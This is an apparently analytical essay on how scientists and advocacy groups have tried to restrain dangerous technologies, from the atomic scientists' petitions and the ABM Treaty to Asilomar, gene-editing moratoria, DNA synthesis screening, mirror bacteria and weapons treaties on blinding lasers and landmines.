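Nichols had also misrepresented the scientists' views in his covering letter. In a poll at the Chicago laboratory, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender. Nichols combined the two groups and later wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". But 72% wanted a demonstration before full use, counting both the 46% and those who preferred a demonstration in the United States. Because the petition and the poll both went through Nichols and Groves, the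 two men could decide how to present the scientists' opinions to their superiors.

The petition would probably have failed even if Truman had read it. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, opposed using the bomb without warning. He met Truman and argued that an invasion would be unnecessary, but didn't change the decision. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it wouldn't be enough. The military issued the order to drop the bombs on 25 July, the same day Nichols forwarded the petition. Szilard didn't expect to change the decision, but he wanted scientists to put their opposition on record.

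The signers of Szilard's petition took a risk. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents that Groves was looking for grounds to act against Szilard while Szilard was still gathering names. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few signers kept working in the weapons industry, because they either couldn't get security clearance or objected to the work. The petition remained classified until 1958.

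Palladium attributes Szilard's failure partly to poor organisation and contrasts him with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research. In 1940 Bush won over people in the military, Congress and the White House before he saw Roosevelt, who then approved his new research agency in less than ten minutes. Bush was the better politician, but he also had an easier request. He offered a president new weapons as war approached, while Szilard asked one to hold back a weapon that had cost $2 billion. Bush had less success when he asked for restraint. In September 1944 he and his deputy, James Conant, recommended sharing scientific information internationally and warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

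### Civilian control of atomic energy

After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. In October 1945 Congress began considering the May-Johnson bill, which the military backed and which would have given the military control of atomic energy policy. Scientists at the Manhattan Project's sites formed associations to oppose the bill, and these joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn, where they lobbied, gave interviews and spoke on the radio. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill to put a civilian commission in charge.

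In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring revived support for military control. McMahon's supporters accepted a formal liaison role for the military and strict secrecy rules, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, in August.

FAS's *President's Message* credits the scientists with winning civilian control. An opponent's reaction is better evidence than a group's own account, and Palladium reports that Groves was so angry about the act that he speculated Szilard had written it. The timing also supports the scientists' claim, because the rival May-Johnson bill had the army's backing and a two-month head start.

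The rival explanation is that politicians wanted civilian control anyway. Truman came to favour it, and Congress had little reason to give the army permanent charge of a new industry. The scientists probably had the most influence by delaying the first bill until a better one was available, and by explaining a technology that almost nobody in Congress understood.

The act achieved the third level of effect, a binding rule, and the government complied. But the act didn't slow weapons production. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, most of them built by the civilians in charge of the American programme.

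### Why international control failed

While Congress debated the McMahon bill, the scientists came close to writing American foreign policy. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee on international control, and its consultants, led by Oppenheimer, drafted what became the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. States would keep their power stations and run them on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for weapons.

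Uranium controls and denatured fuel had both appeared in the Franck Report nine months earlier. Officials rejected these ideas in the summer of 1945, but a State Department plan included them by the following March, which supports Adler's view that experts can matter even after losing a particular decision. Denaturing didn't work as well as the planners hoped, and soon after the plan became public, other scientists criticised it for relying on the method.

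Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June, also made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little in the early stages. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all atomic bombs be destroyed within three months and that each country set its own penalties for violations. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

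Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Some American supporters of international control mainly wanted to look responsive to public concern and to blame the Soviet Union if the talks collapsed.

Civilian control had been a much smaller request than international control. It needed only Congress to pass a bill and the president to sign it, and existing American institutions could enforce it. The army lost some authority, but the country kept all its bombs. International control required the United States to give up a monopoly and the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, and no higher authority could compel either government to keep its word. Public support for international control was also weaker than it looked. In October 1945, 67% of Americans wanted the great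 powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council.

Burja and Lerangis's conclusion needs qualifying. Truman could decide whether to bomb Hiroshima and whether to sign an act of Congress, but he couldn't have brought about international control without Stalin's agreement, even if he had been fully committed to it.

### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

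In July 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a summer home. They met in Canada because the American government had refused visas to scientists from eastern Europe (caption in Bernstein 1987, in *Leo Szilard*). The Pugwash conferences became a regular event. The participants couldn't negotiate for their governments, but they could discuss ideas that diplomats might not want to raise officially.

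One of these ideas was that defending a country against missiles could make everyone less safe. Suppose a government believes it can deter an attack only if 50 of its warheads would reach the enemy. If the enemy has no defences, 50 warheads are enough. If the enemy builds a system that may stop 60% of them, the government needs 125. If war then breaks out and the system stops only 10%, about 112 warheads get through instead of 50, so the defence has made the war much more destructive.

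Szilard was among the first to warn about nuclear weapons. He spent two hours with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1960 and later moved to Washington to advise the Kennedy administration, but Bernstein says Szilard had minimal influence on it. Others who shared his concerns had better connections. Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, had attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow.

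Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with missile defence. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin defended it to President Lyndon Johnson as a way to save lives. Five years later, both countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that meetings such as the Pugwash conferences helped to change Soviet minds, because Soviet scientists heard the American case against missile defence and took it to their leaders. Evangelista thinks the centralised Soviet system made leaders hard to reach, but allowed anyone who did reach them to have a large effect.

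Adler emphasises that the argument came from American experts at universities and research institutes, some of whom later joined the government. No one had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on these experts' theories and models rather than on experience.

The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was following its interests. Its missile defence system around Moscow was expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly allowed a new American system to go ahead. A treaty would save the Soviet Union from a race it might lose. This motive seems at least as important as anything said at Pugwash. But a government has to work out what its interests are, and in 1967 Kosygin evidently didn't think limits on missile defence served them. Experts may have supplied the reasoning for a treaty, and the threat of an American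 system made the matter urgent.

The ABM Treaty is also weaker evidence of advocacy groups' influence than of experts' influence. Many of the people Adler describes advised the government or worked on its contracts, and not all of them wanted disarmament. According to FAS's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin divided American scientists into three camps in 1962. One, which began with the Franck Report, wanted to control nuclear weapons, while the other two wanted, to different degrees, to contain the Soviet Union.

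### Mass protest and the 1963 test ban

The campaign against nuclear testing relied much more on public pressure. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people around the world began to worry about radioactive fallout in their food. New organisations formed, including the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in the United States and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

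The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing later that year, though the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, gives protest much of the credit for pushing reluctant governments towards restraint. There is direct evidence that campaigners took part in the final stages of the 1963 test ban treaty. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, then helped organise public support for the treaty before the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

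But both governments had other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them. Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would hinder China's nuclear programme, and both countries had just completed large series of tests and could continue underground. The terms of the treaty are consistent with both explanations. It banned the tests that produced the fallout that people were protesting, as Wittner's argument would predict. But these were also the easiest tests to detect from a distance, so the Soviet Union could sign without letting inspectors in.

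Scientists disagreed about this campaign too. In 1960 Szilard and his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner criticised the effort to reach a test ban. Szilard warned that the proposed inspection posts would "lead to friction". He thought some further testing might even help arms control if it produced mobile missiles that an enemy couldn't destroy in a surprise attack.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, so the campaign achieved the fifth level of effect for the danger that had led most people to join it. The campaign did much less to reduce the danger of nuclear war. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, but it did so underground.

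### Who decides, and with whose ideas

The two accounts disagree partly about what counts as influence. Burja and Lerangis ask whether outsiders can reliably get the decision they want. Bohr and Szilard couldn't, and later successes don't show that anyone else could have counted on it. Adler asks where the ideas behind a policy came from, which may have little to do with who won an argument ten years earlier.

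Burja and Lerangis better explain the events of 1944 and 1945, when a few people were making secret decisions under a deadline and the scientists couldn't appeal to voters or Congress. Their account explains the campaign for the McMahon Act less well, because scientists who held no office helped defeat a bill the army wanted. Palladium accepts that this campaign worked "to an extent" but points out that the scientists still didn't gain control.

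Adler's account fits the ABM Treaty better, but it can't explain by itself why the Acheson-Lilienthal plan failed. That plan also came from prominent experts with a shared theory, and for a few months it had official support. The difference in 1972 was that both governments wanted what the experts recommended. In *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, Adler and Haas (1992) themselves say that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create. In *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2013) adds that the internal dynamics of such communities help explain why some have more influence than others. The atomic scientists of 1945 were divided, so officials could quote Oppenheimer against Franck.

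This gives advocacy groups a reason to develop detailed proposals before any government wants them. When a crisis or a change of government creates an opening, officials may have little time to devise a policy and may adopt one that already exists. But a group can't choose when this happens, and it may wait decades.

### How long the gains lasted

The McMahon Act's central principle, civilian control, has survived. Congress replaced the original commission in the 1970s, but a civilian department still builds American nuclear weapons. The 1963 test ban also remains in force, although France and China never signed it and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

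Limits on the weapons themselves have been less durable. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after thirty years, to build missile defences the treaty prohibited. A 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Russian land-based medium-range missiles ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each to deploy 1,550 warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The newer treaty banning nuclear weapons is no substitute, because no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

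The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads today, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The end of the Cold War probably explains more of this reduction than any campaign, but arms control treaties helped organise and verify it. Although a government can leave a treaty within months, it would need many years to rebuild tens of thousands of dismantled warheads.

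## Biologists and nanotechnologists who set their own limits

Physicists had to persuade governments to limit nuclear weapons because governments owned them. Biologists mostly choose their own experiments, so they can restrain a technology for a while by stopping work. How long this lasts depends partly on who can punish scientists who continue the work.

| What scientists wanted to limit | Who could punish a breach |
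|---|---|
| Moving genes between species (1974) | At first colleagues and suppliers, later research funders |
| Making viruses more dangerous (2014) | The American government, for work it paid for |
| Editing the genes of future children (2015) | Courts, in countries with a suitable law |
| Selling DNA from dangerous viruses (2009) | Large customers |
| Building mirror-image bacteria (2024) | Research funders |
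| Building machines that copy themselves (2000) | Nobody |

### An embargo and a moratorium

According to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010), when biologists considered a moratorium in 1974, their closest precedent was physicists' 1940 agreement to keep nuclear fission research from Germany. Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* describes an earlier attempt that failed. In 1939 Szilard and his allies asked Frédéric Joliot in Paris to delay publishing his results if American physicists did the same. Joliot called the idea reasonable but published anyway, and his American rivals then published too.

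The second attempt worked because the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before publishing them. Nearly all nuclear physics papers went through one journal, *Physical Review*, so a physicist who ignored the embargo would have struggled to publish. Maurer thinks the missing results led German scientists to take a harder route to a reactor and helped prevent them from building one that worked.

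The biologists' worries began in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, where he planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan on a summer course, and her instructor phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed the experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

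A single phone call had persuaded one laboratory to reconsider, but by 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, and many more laboratories could try it. Berg and ten colleagues published their call for a moratorium in the summer of 1974. The moratorium covered experiments that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could copy itself.

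No American official could punish a scientist who ignored the letter, but the field was small, so colleagues would probably have found out. According to Peterson, a supplier also helped by enclosing a notice with its enzymes saying that it had supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the deferred experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council, which funded much of the country's molecular biology, went further and effectively banned the experiments. British scientists were already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

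### How Asilomar's rules gained force

In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the letter asking for it, now wanted it to end. Andrew Lewis, a virologist, thought work with animal viruses should wait until scientists had developed safer ways to carry the DNA.

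Berg later said that the debate turned when someone suggested matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, urged his colleagues to breed bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would depend less on everybody being careful. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that scientists might be liable for any harm they caused, and that the secretary of labor might write their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree. The next day all but four or five voted for a statement that allowed most work to resume with precautions but ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

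The day after the vote, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. NIH had no legal power to regulate research and too few staff to monitor it, so it relied heavily on university committees. But it could withdraw grants, which most academic biologists needed.

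That power now extends beyond the research NIH pays for. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* also covers privately funded projects at any organisation that receives NIH money for this kind of research. If a project breaches the guidelines, NIH may suspend or end the organisation's awards for such research. Suppose a university gets $1 million from a donor for an experiment that breaks the guidelines, and $30 million from NIH for other genetic research. The university has a strong reason to stop the experiment, because it could lose far more than the donor gave.

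Companies without grants were harder to regulate. In the late 1970s the government brought some of them under the guidelines through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which announced that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if developers had followed the guidelines. Britain gave its Health and Safety Commission legal authority over both industrial and academic laboratories. The US Congress considered several bills that would have created rules with wider legal force, but it passed none, partly because American scientists, who had themselves asked for rules, lobbied to keep the matter with NIH.

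The guidelines didn't prevent every breach. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified during the race to clone the insulin gene. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only when a journalist reported it in 1977.

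People disagree about how much credit Asilomar deserves as self-regulation. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of the first NIH guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. Maurer replies, in effect, that asking a government for rules is a limited kind of self-governance. He is more impressed that the scientists suppressed certain experiments until the government could act. The rules that lasted for decades were backed by money, while this purely voluntary restraint lasted about seven months, among a small number of laboratories that expected it to end soon.

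It is also unclear whether the rules made anyone safer. Scientists reviewed the evidence at workshops in 1977 and 1978 and concluded that the worst fears would not come true. NIH then relaxed the guidelines. The scientists at Asilomar had achieved the first four levels of effect, but there may have been little danger to reduce. Fredrickson thinks it is unfair to hold this against them, since nobody there could have known it.

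### Who was missing at Asilomar

On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The group did "not believe that the molecular biology community" could regulate the work wisely on its own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had invited one member of the group, Jonathan Beckwith, but he couldn't come, and they turned down the junior researcher he suggested in his place.

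The organisers also kept biological warfare off the agenda, along with the question of whether to do the research at all. Commercial interests received little scrutiny. Yi notes that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg knew about the university's plans.

The organisers had a practical reason for keeping the agenda narrow. If the scientists had spent four days arguing about the future of genetic engineering, they might have gone home without any safety rules, and Congress might then have imposed sweeping restrictions that were hard to undo. But this defence rests on the assumption that the public would have chosen badly. In 1977, a review board of mostly ordinary citizens led hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city then allowed the research with some extra precautions. One university city may not be typical,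 but its citizens did not show the panic that many scientists had feared.

NIH later corrected some of the exclusion. Fredrickson, who became its director in 1975, invited public comment on the guidelines, and people from outside science eventually made up a third of the main advisory committee. He knew that a government agency would have trouble defending its rules if it ignored the public, whereas the organisers of a scientific conference could invite whomever they liked.

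Peterson describes some commentators who think the Asilomar approach could work again only in a field that is new, has few scientists and has not yet attracted commercial interest. Later attempts at restraint usually lacked at least one of these advantages.

### The 2014 pause on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two research teams caused alarm by altering H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between mammals. Flu researchers paused such experiments early in 2012 and resumed them a year later. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories admitted to incidents involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox.

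The Cambridge Working Group (2014), which began with 18 scientists and other experts, argued that an accident with a newly created strain could start an uncontrollable outbreak. It wanted researchers to curtail such work until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits, including a comparison with safer experiments. It suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. A rival group, Scientists for Science, defended the research as useful for public health.

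That October, the White House suspended new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It asked scientists who already had federal money to pause voluntarily. The policy closely matched what the Cambridge Working Group had requested three months earlier, so the group probably had some influence. But the laboratory incidents had also embarrassed the government, and officials might have acted without any statement from scientists. The incidents may explain the timing better than the choice of policy, since officials could have simply tightened laboratory procedures.

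The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a process for reviewing such experiments before funding them. The pause therefore led to a lasting rule, but one that depended on federal funding. *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that American oversight of research with potential for misuse did not cover work funded by companies or charities. It also applied only to listed organisms and seven types of experiment, which would have excluded the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, one of the projects that had prompted the government to create the oversight system.

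Journals might catch some of what funders miss, because most academic scientists need to publish. At a National Academies workshop, a specialist in European science policy described editors' power to stop a paper (*Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, 2018). But many editors are volunteers with little training in security, and they see a paper only after the experiment is over. Scientists also increasingly post their papers online before review. Breit could impose his embargo in 1940 because physicists had few ways to reach their colleagues other than journals.

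The American government took up the issue again in 2025. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page, NIH announced after a presidential order in May that it would end or suspend support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research here means work that makes an infectious agent more harmful or more transmissible. The argument over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory probably influenced the new policy more than a statement that scientists had signed eleven years earlier.

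### Editing the genes of future children

Funders can also punish a scientist who takes an experiment abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by altering their bone marrow cells. The patients couldn't have passed these changes to their children. Cline's university review board had rejected the protocol, and he lost all his federal research funding, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*.

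Changing an embryo's genes is a more serious step because the person's descendants may inherit the change. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on the subject in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate, but nobody at the summit could punish a scientist who went ahead.

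In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third such child was born the next year. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had raised the alarm publicly. A profession can't even shame someone for breaking its rules if the people who know about it keep it to themselves.

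Scientists around the world condemned He, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. Chinese investigators said he had raised the money himself, so the threat of losing public grants, which had worked against Cline, might not have stopped him.

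The summit still gave other scientists a shared standard by which to judge He, and it may have discouraged people who cared more about their reputations than he did. But governments made the more durable changes. China amended its criminal law, and since 2021 implanting an edited embryo has been punishable by up to seven years in prison. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the FDA from considering such trials. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, he needed permission from the health ministry, which called such work premature.

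In March 2019 Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in asking countries to adopt a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. The same year, the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to pursue it. Both presented their work as research into safety, but companies with private investors have less to fear from NIH than university scientists do. They also have a reason to look for a country that permits what the United States does not. An international moratorium would make that harder if enough governments turned it into law.

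### When customers enforce a code

In 2006 reporters from the Guardian ordered fragments of smallpox DNA from companies that synthesize DNA, and none flagged the orders as suspicious. Oye (2012), in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*, thinks the resulting article pushed the industry to act. The reporters had also approached Randy Rettberg, who ran a competition for student biologists. He suspected their motives, and later said he would have reported them to the FBI if he had known more about law enforcement. Oye argues that if Rettberg had reported them, there would have been no embarrassing story and probably no new safeguards.

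By November 2009 two groups of companies had published rival codes for screening DNA orders. Under both codes, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology, software compared each order with the DNA of known pathogens, and a human expert then checked any close match and the customer. The two largest suppliers had wanted to replace the experts with an automatic check against a list, which would have been cheaper but would have missed more. They backed down after other companies objected. One of the resulting codes came from five companies that together had more than 80% of the world market.

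Maurer's theory is that private groups can enforce such codes without a state when other businesses need to buy from them or sell to them. Fire insurers in the nineteenth century wrote safety codes and hired inspectors because careless customers cost them money. This led to Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body. Using it was optional, but manufacturers regularly lost customers if they didn't.

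Suppliers can have the same power over buyers. In the 1930s an American fashion guild whose members made 60% of the country's quality women's clothing refused to sell to shops that broke its rules. At least 12,000 retailers complied, though more than half protested that the guild had coerced them. The Supreme Court eventually struck the scheme down under antitrust law.

As with other promises, this works only if customers are likely to notice cheating and the company would then lose more than it had gained by cheating. Maurer adds that enforcement is more reliable if the enforcers would suffer from a breach, as fire insurers would.

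DNA companies met some of these conditions. Screening was cheap, and orders for pathogen DNA made up only about 1% of the market, so a company couldn't survive on suspicious customers alone. The drug company AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to screen. If a supplier would save $200,000 a year by not screening but would lose a $5 million customer who found out, then by the condition g ≤ pL it should screen if the chance of discovery is at least 4%. Maurer observed that if companies comply because they could not otherwise compete, "there is really nothing voluntary about it."

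But large customers can only punish companies that want their business. Someone trying to build a virus needs just one supplier that doesn't screen, or one whose screening is easy to fool. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Because the fragments were disguised, some of the 36 suppliers may have screened the orders and missed them. The result suggests that a drug company may learn little about how well a supplier screens by asking whether it does. One of the industry groups had considered testing its members with fake orders, which would have been a better check.

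Governments have moved slowly towards requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. American guidance for suppliers began as voluntary advice in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration adopted a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened, which would have extended the method that had worked after Asilomar. The presidential order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline, leaving researchers and suppliers unsure which rules applied. A 2023 bill requiring all American suppliers to screen orders failed, and in early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced another. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

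If one country passed a law, buyers could still turn to suppliers elsewhere or to machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves. But the law could bind domestic companies that have no large customers to lose.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists working on mirror life warned of its dangers much earlier in the technology's development. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things consistently use one form for their proteins and the opposite one for their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might be unable to attack it. They thought building one would take at least a decade, and asked scientists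 not to try and funders not to pay for it.

Some of the scientists behind the warning were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Her decision made the warning more credible, since she lost a line of research by supporting it. It also meant that one of the few laboratories that might have made progress was no longer trying.

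The case fits Peterson's conditions unusually well. Few scientists have the skills, nobody is selling a mirror bacterium, and the work is expensive enough that funders could stop most of it. Supporters of the warning held meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. These early results are mostly attention and promises.

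The hardest disagreement is over where to stop. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and few scientists want to ban them. A mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, would help produce these drugs but would also bring scientists closer to building a mirror cell. One reason restraint was easy in 2024 was that companies did not depend on mirror ribosomes, and that could change. Nobody can yet build a mirror cell, so the scientists' promise has also not been tested in the way the gene-editing summit's position was when He Jiankui created gene-edited babies.

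### Rules for machines that never arrived

Campaigners on nanotechnology started even earlier. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, and warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded that year, published safety guidelines in 2000 and revised them in 2006. The institute advised developers not to build self-copying machines that could survive in nature, and suggested, for instance, making them depend on a fuel found only in the laboratory. At Asilomar, Brenner had proposed much the same safeguard for bacteria.

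The guidelines relied on developers to assess themselves, as chemical companies had under Responsible Care. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded in 2002, worried more that small factories based on this technology would set off an arms race. It wanted international control, but neither group had the power to punish anyone.

But researchers never managed to build the machines, so there was nobody to punish. The lack of accidents doesn't show that the guidelines worked. The groups may not have been poor advocates either, even though no treaty followed, since governments had little reason to negotiate over a machine that didn't exist. In 2004 Drexler and Phoenix themselves argued that manufacturing at this scale wouldn't need self-copying machines that could spread out of control.

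Regulators did address a different danger, that tiny particles in ordinary products might be toxic. Since 2013, for example, the European Union has required cosmetics companies to identify such ingredients on their labels. The Foresight Institute's guidelines were little help with that problem because they were written for a different kind of nanotechnology.

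## Comparing campaigns for weapons treaties

Governments don't depend on grants or customers the way biologists and DNA suppliers do, so groups that want them to give up a weapon usually campaign for a treaty. Campaigners have sought binding rules against blinding lasers, landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The results range from a ban on blinding lasers that the main military powers accepted to talks on autonomous weapons that have gone on since 2014 without producing a ban.

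| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of treaty | 1995 | 1997 | 2017 | None yet |
| Forum and voting rule | UN weapons convention, consensus | Separate conference, two-thirds majority | UN conference, two-thirds majority | UN weapons convention, consensus |
| Supporting states | About 110 members | 162 members | 122 voted for it, 74 had joined by late 2025 | 98 back a binding instrument or are open to one |
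| Main military powers | Joined | Stayed out | Stayed out | The United States and Russia are opposed |
| Verification | None | Members' annual reports and the campaign's own researchers | Inspections of members' civilian nuclear sites | Undecided |
| Level of effect | Compliance | Compliance by most members, and some reduced danger | A binding rule, for states without the weapons | Attention, and a promise to draft a text |

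The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Under a two-thirds rule, 43 members would have to vote against the text to block it.

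Real objections to a weapons treaty come mostly from countries that own the weapon or expect to, the countries whose conduct matters most. A majority can adopt the treaty over their objections, but it can't make them join.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then brought together doctors and weapons experts to study the lasers' effects on people. In 1995 Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, publicised American programmes to develop them. The US Defense Department had opposed a ban, but that September it renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it soon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser. The CCW's members adopted a ban in October.

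Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but it doesn't ban production, and it allows lasers that measure distance or disable sensors even if they sometimes blind a soldier. No army relied on the banned kind, and rich armies had reason to fear that an enemy with a cheap version would blind their pilots. In the condition g ≤ pL, the gain from breaking the promise, g, may have been close to zero, which would explain why the ban has held without inspections. The campaign probably mattered most because it won the ban before any army had bought the lasers in quantity and acquired a reason to defend them.

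### How the landmine campaign got round the consensus rule

Armies had used antipersonnel mines for decades and had millions of them when six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. This campaign also began with the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's member states agreed that antipersonnel mines must be detectable and that some must self-destruct after a set time, but they still allowed armies to lay them.

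Canada then offered the campaigners another route. In October 1996 it held a conference in Ottawa where governments that endorsed the goal of a ban could take part fully and the rest could only observe. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited everyone to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty, which left fourteen months to write it. Austria produced a draft, and governments negotiated the final version in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes.

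In Oslo, the United States demanded, among other things, an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and the American delegation gave up. In the CCW, those governments would have had to accept a compromise or end up with no treaty. According to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the annual report of the campaign and its sister coalition on cluster munitions, governments adopted the treaty on 18 September and 122 of them signed it that December. It bans the use, production, storage and transfer of antipersonnel mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

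Campaigners lobbied ministers, advised delegations and brought survivors to the meetings, but they could not have convened the conferences or written the voting rules themselves. They had recruited stronger allies, as Keck and Sikkink describe, although these allies, Canada, Austria and Norway, were not great powers.

### Mines destroyed and mines laid

According to ICBL-CMC, 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. This is the best evidence that the treaty changed what its members did. Armies might have scrapped the older mines anyway, but without the treaty, governments would have had little reason to destroy entire stockpiles by a deadline.

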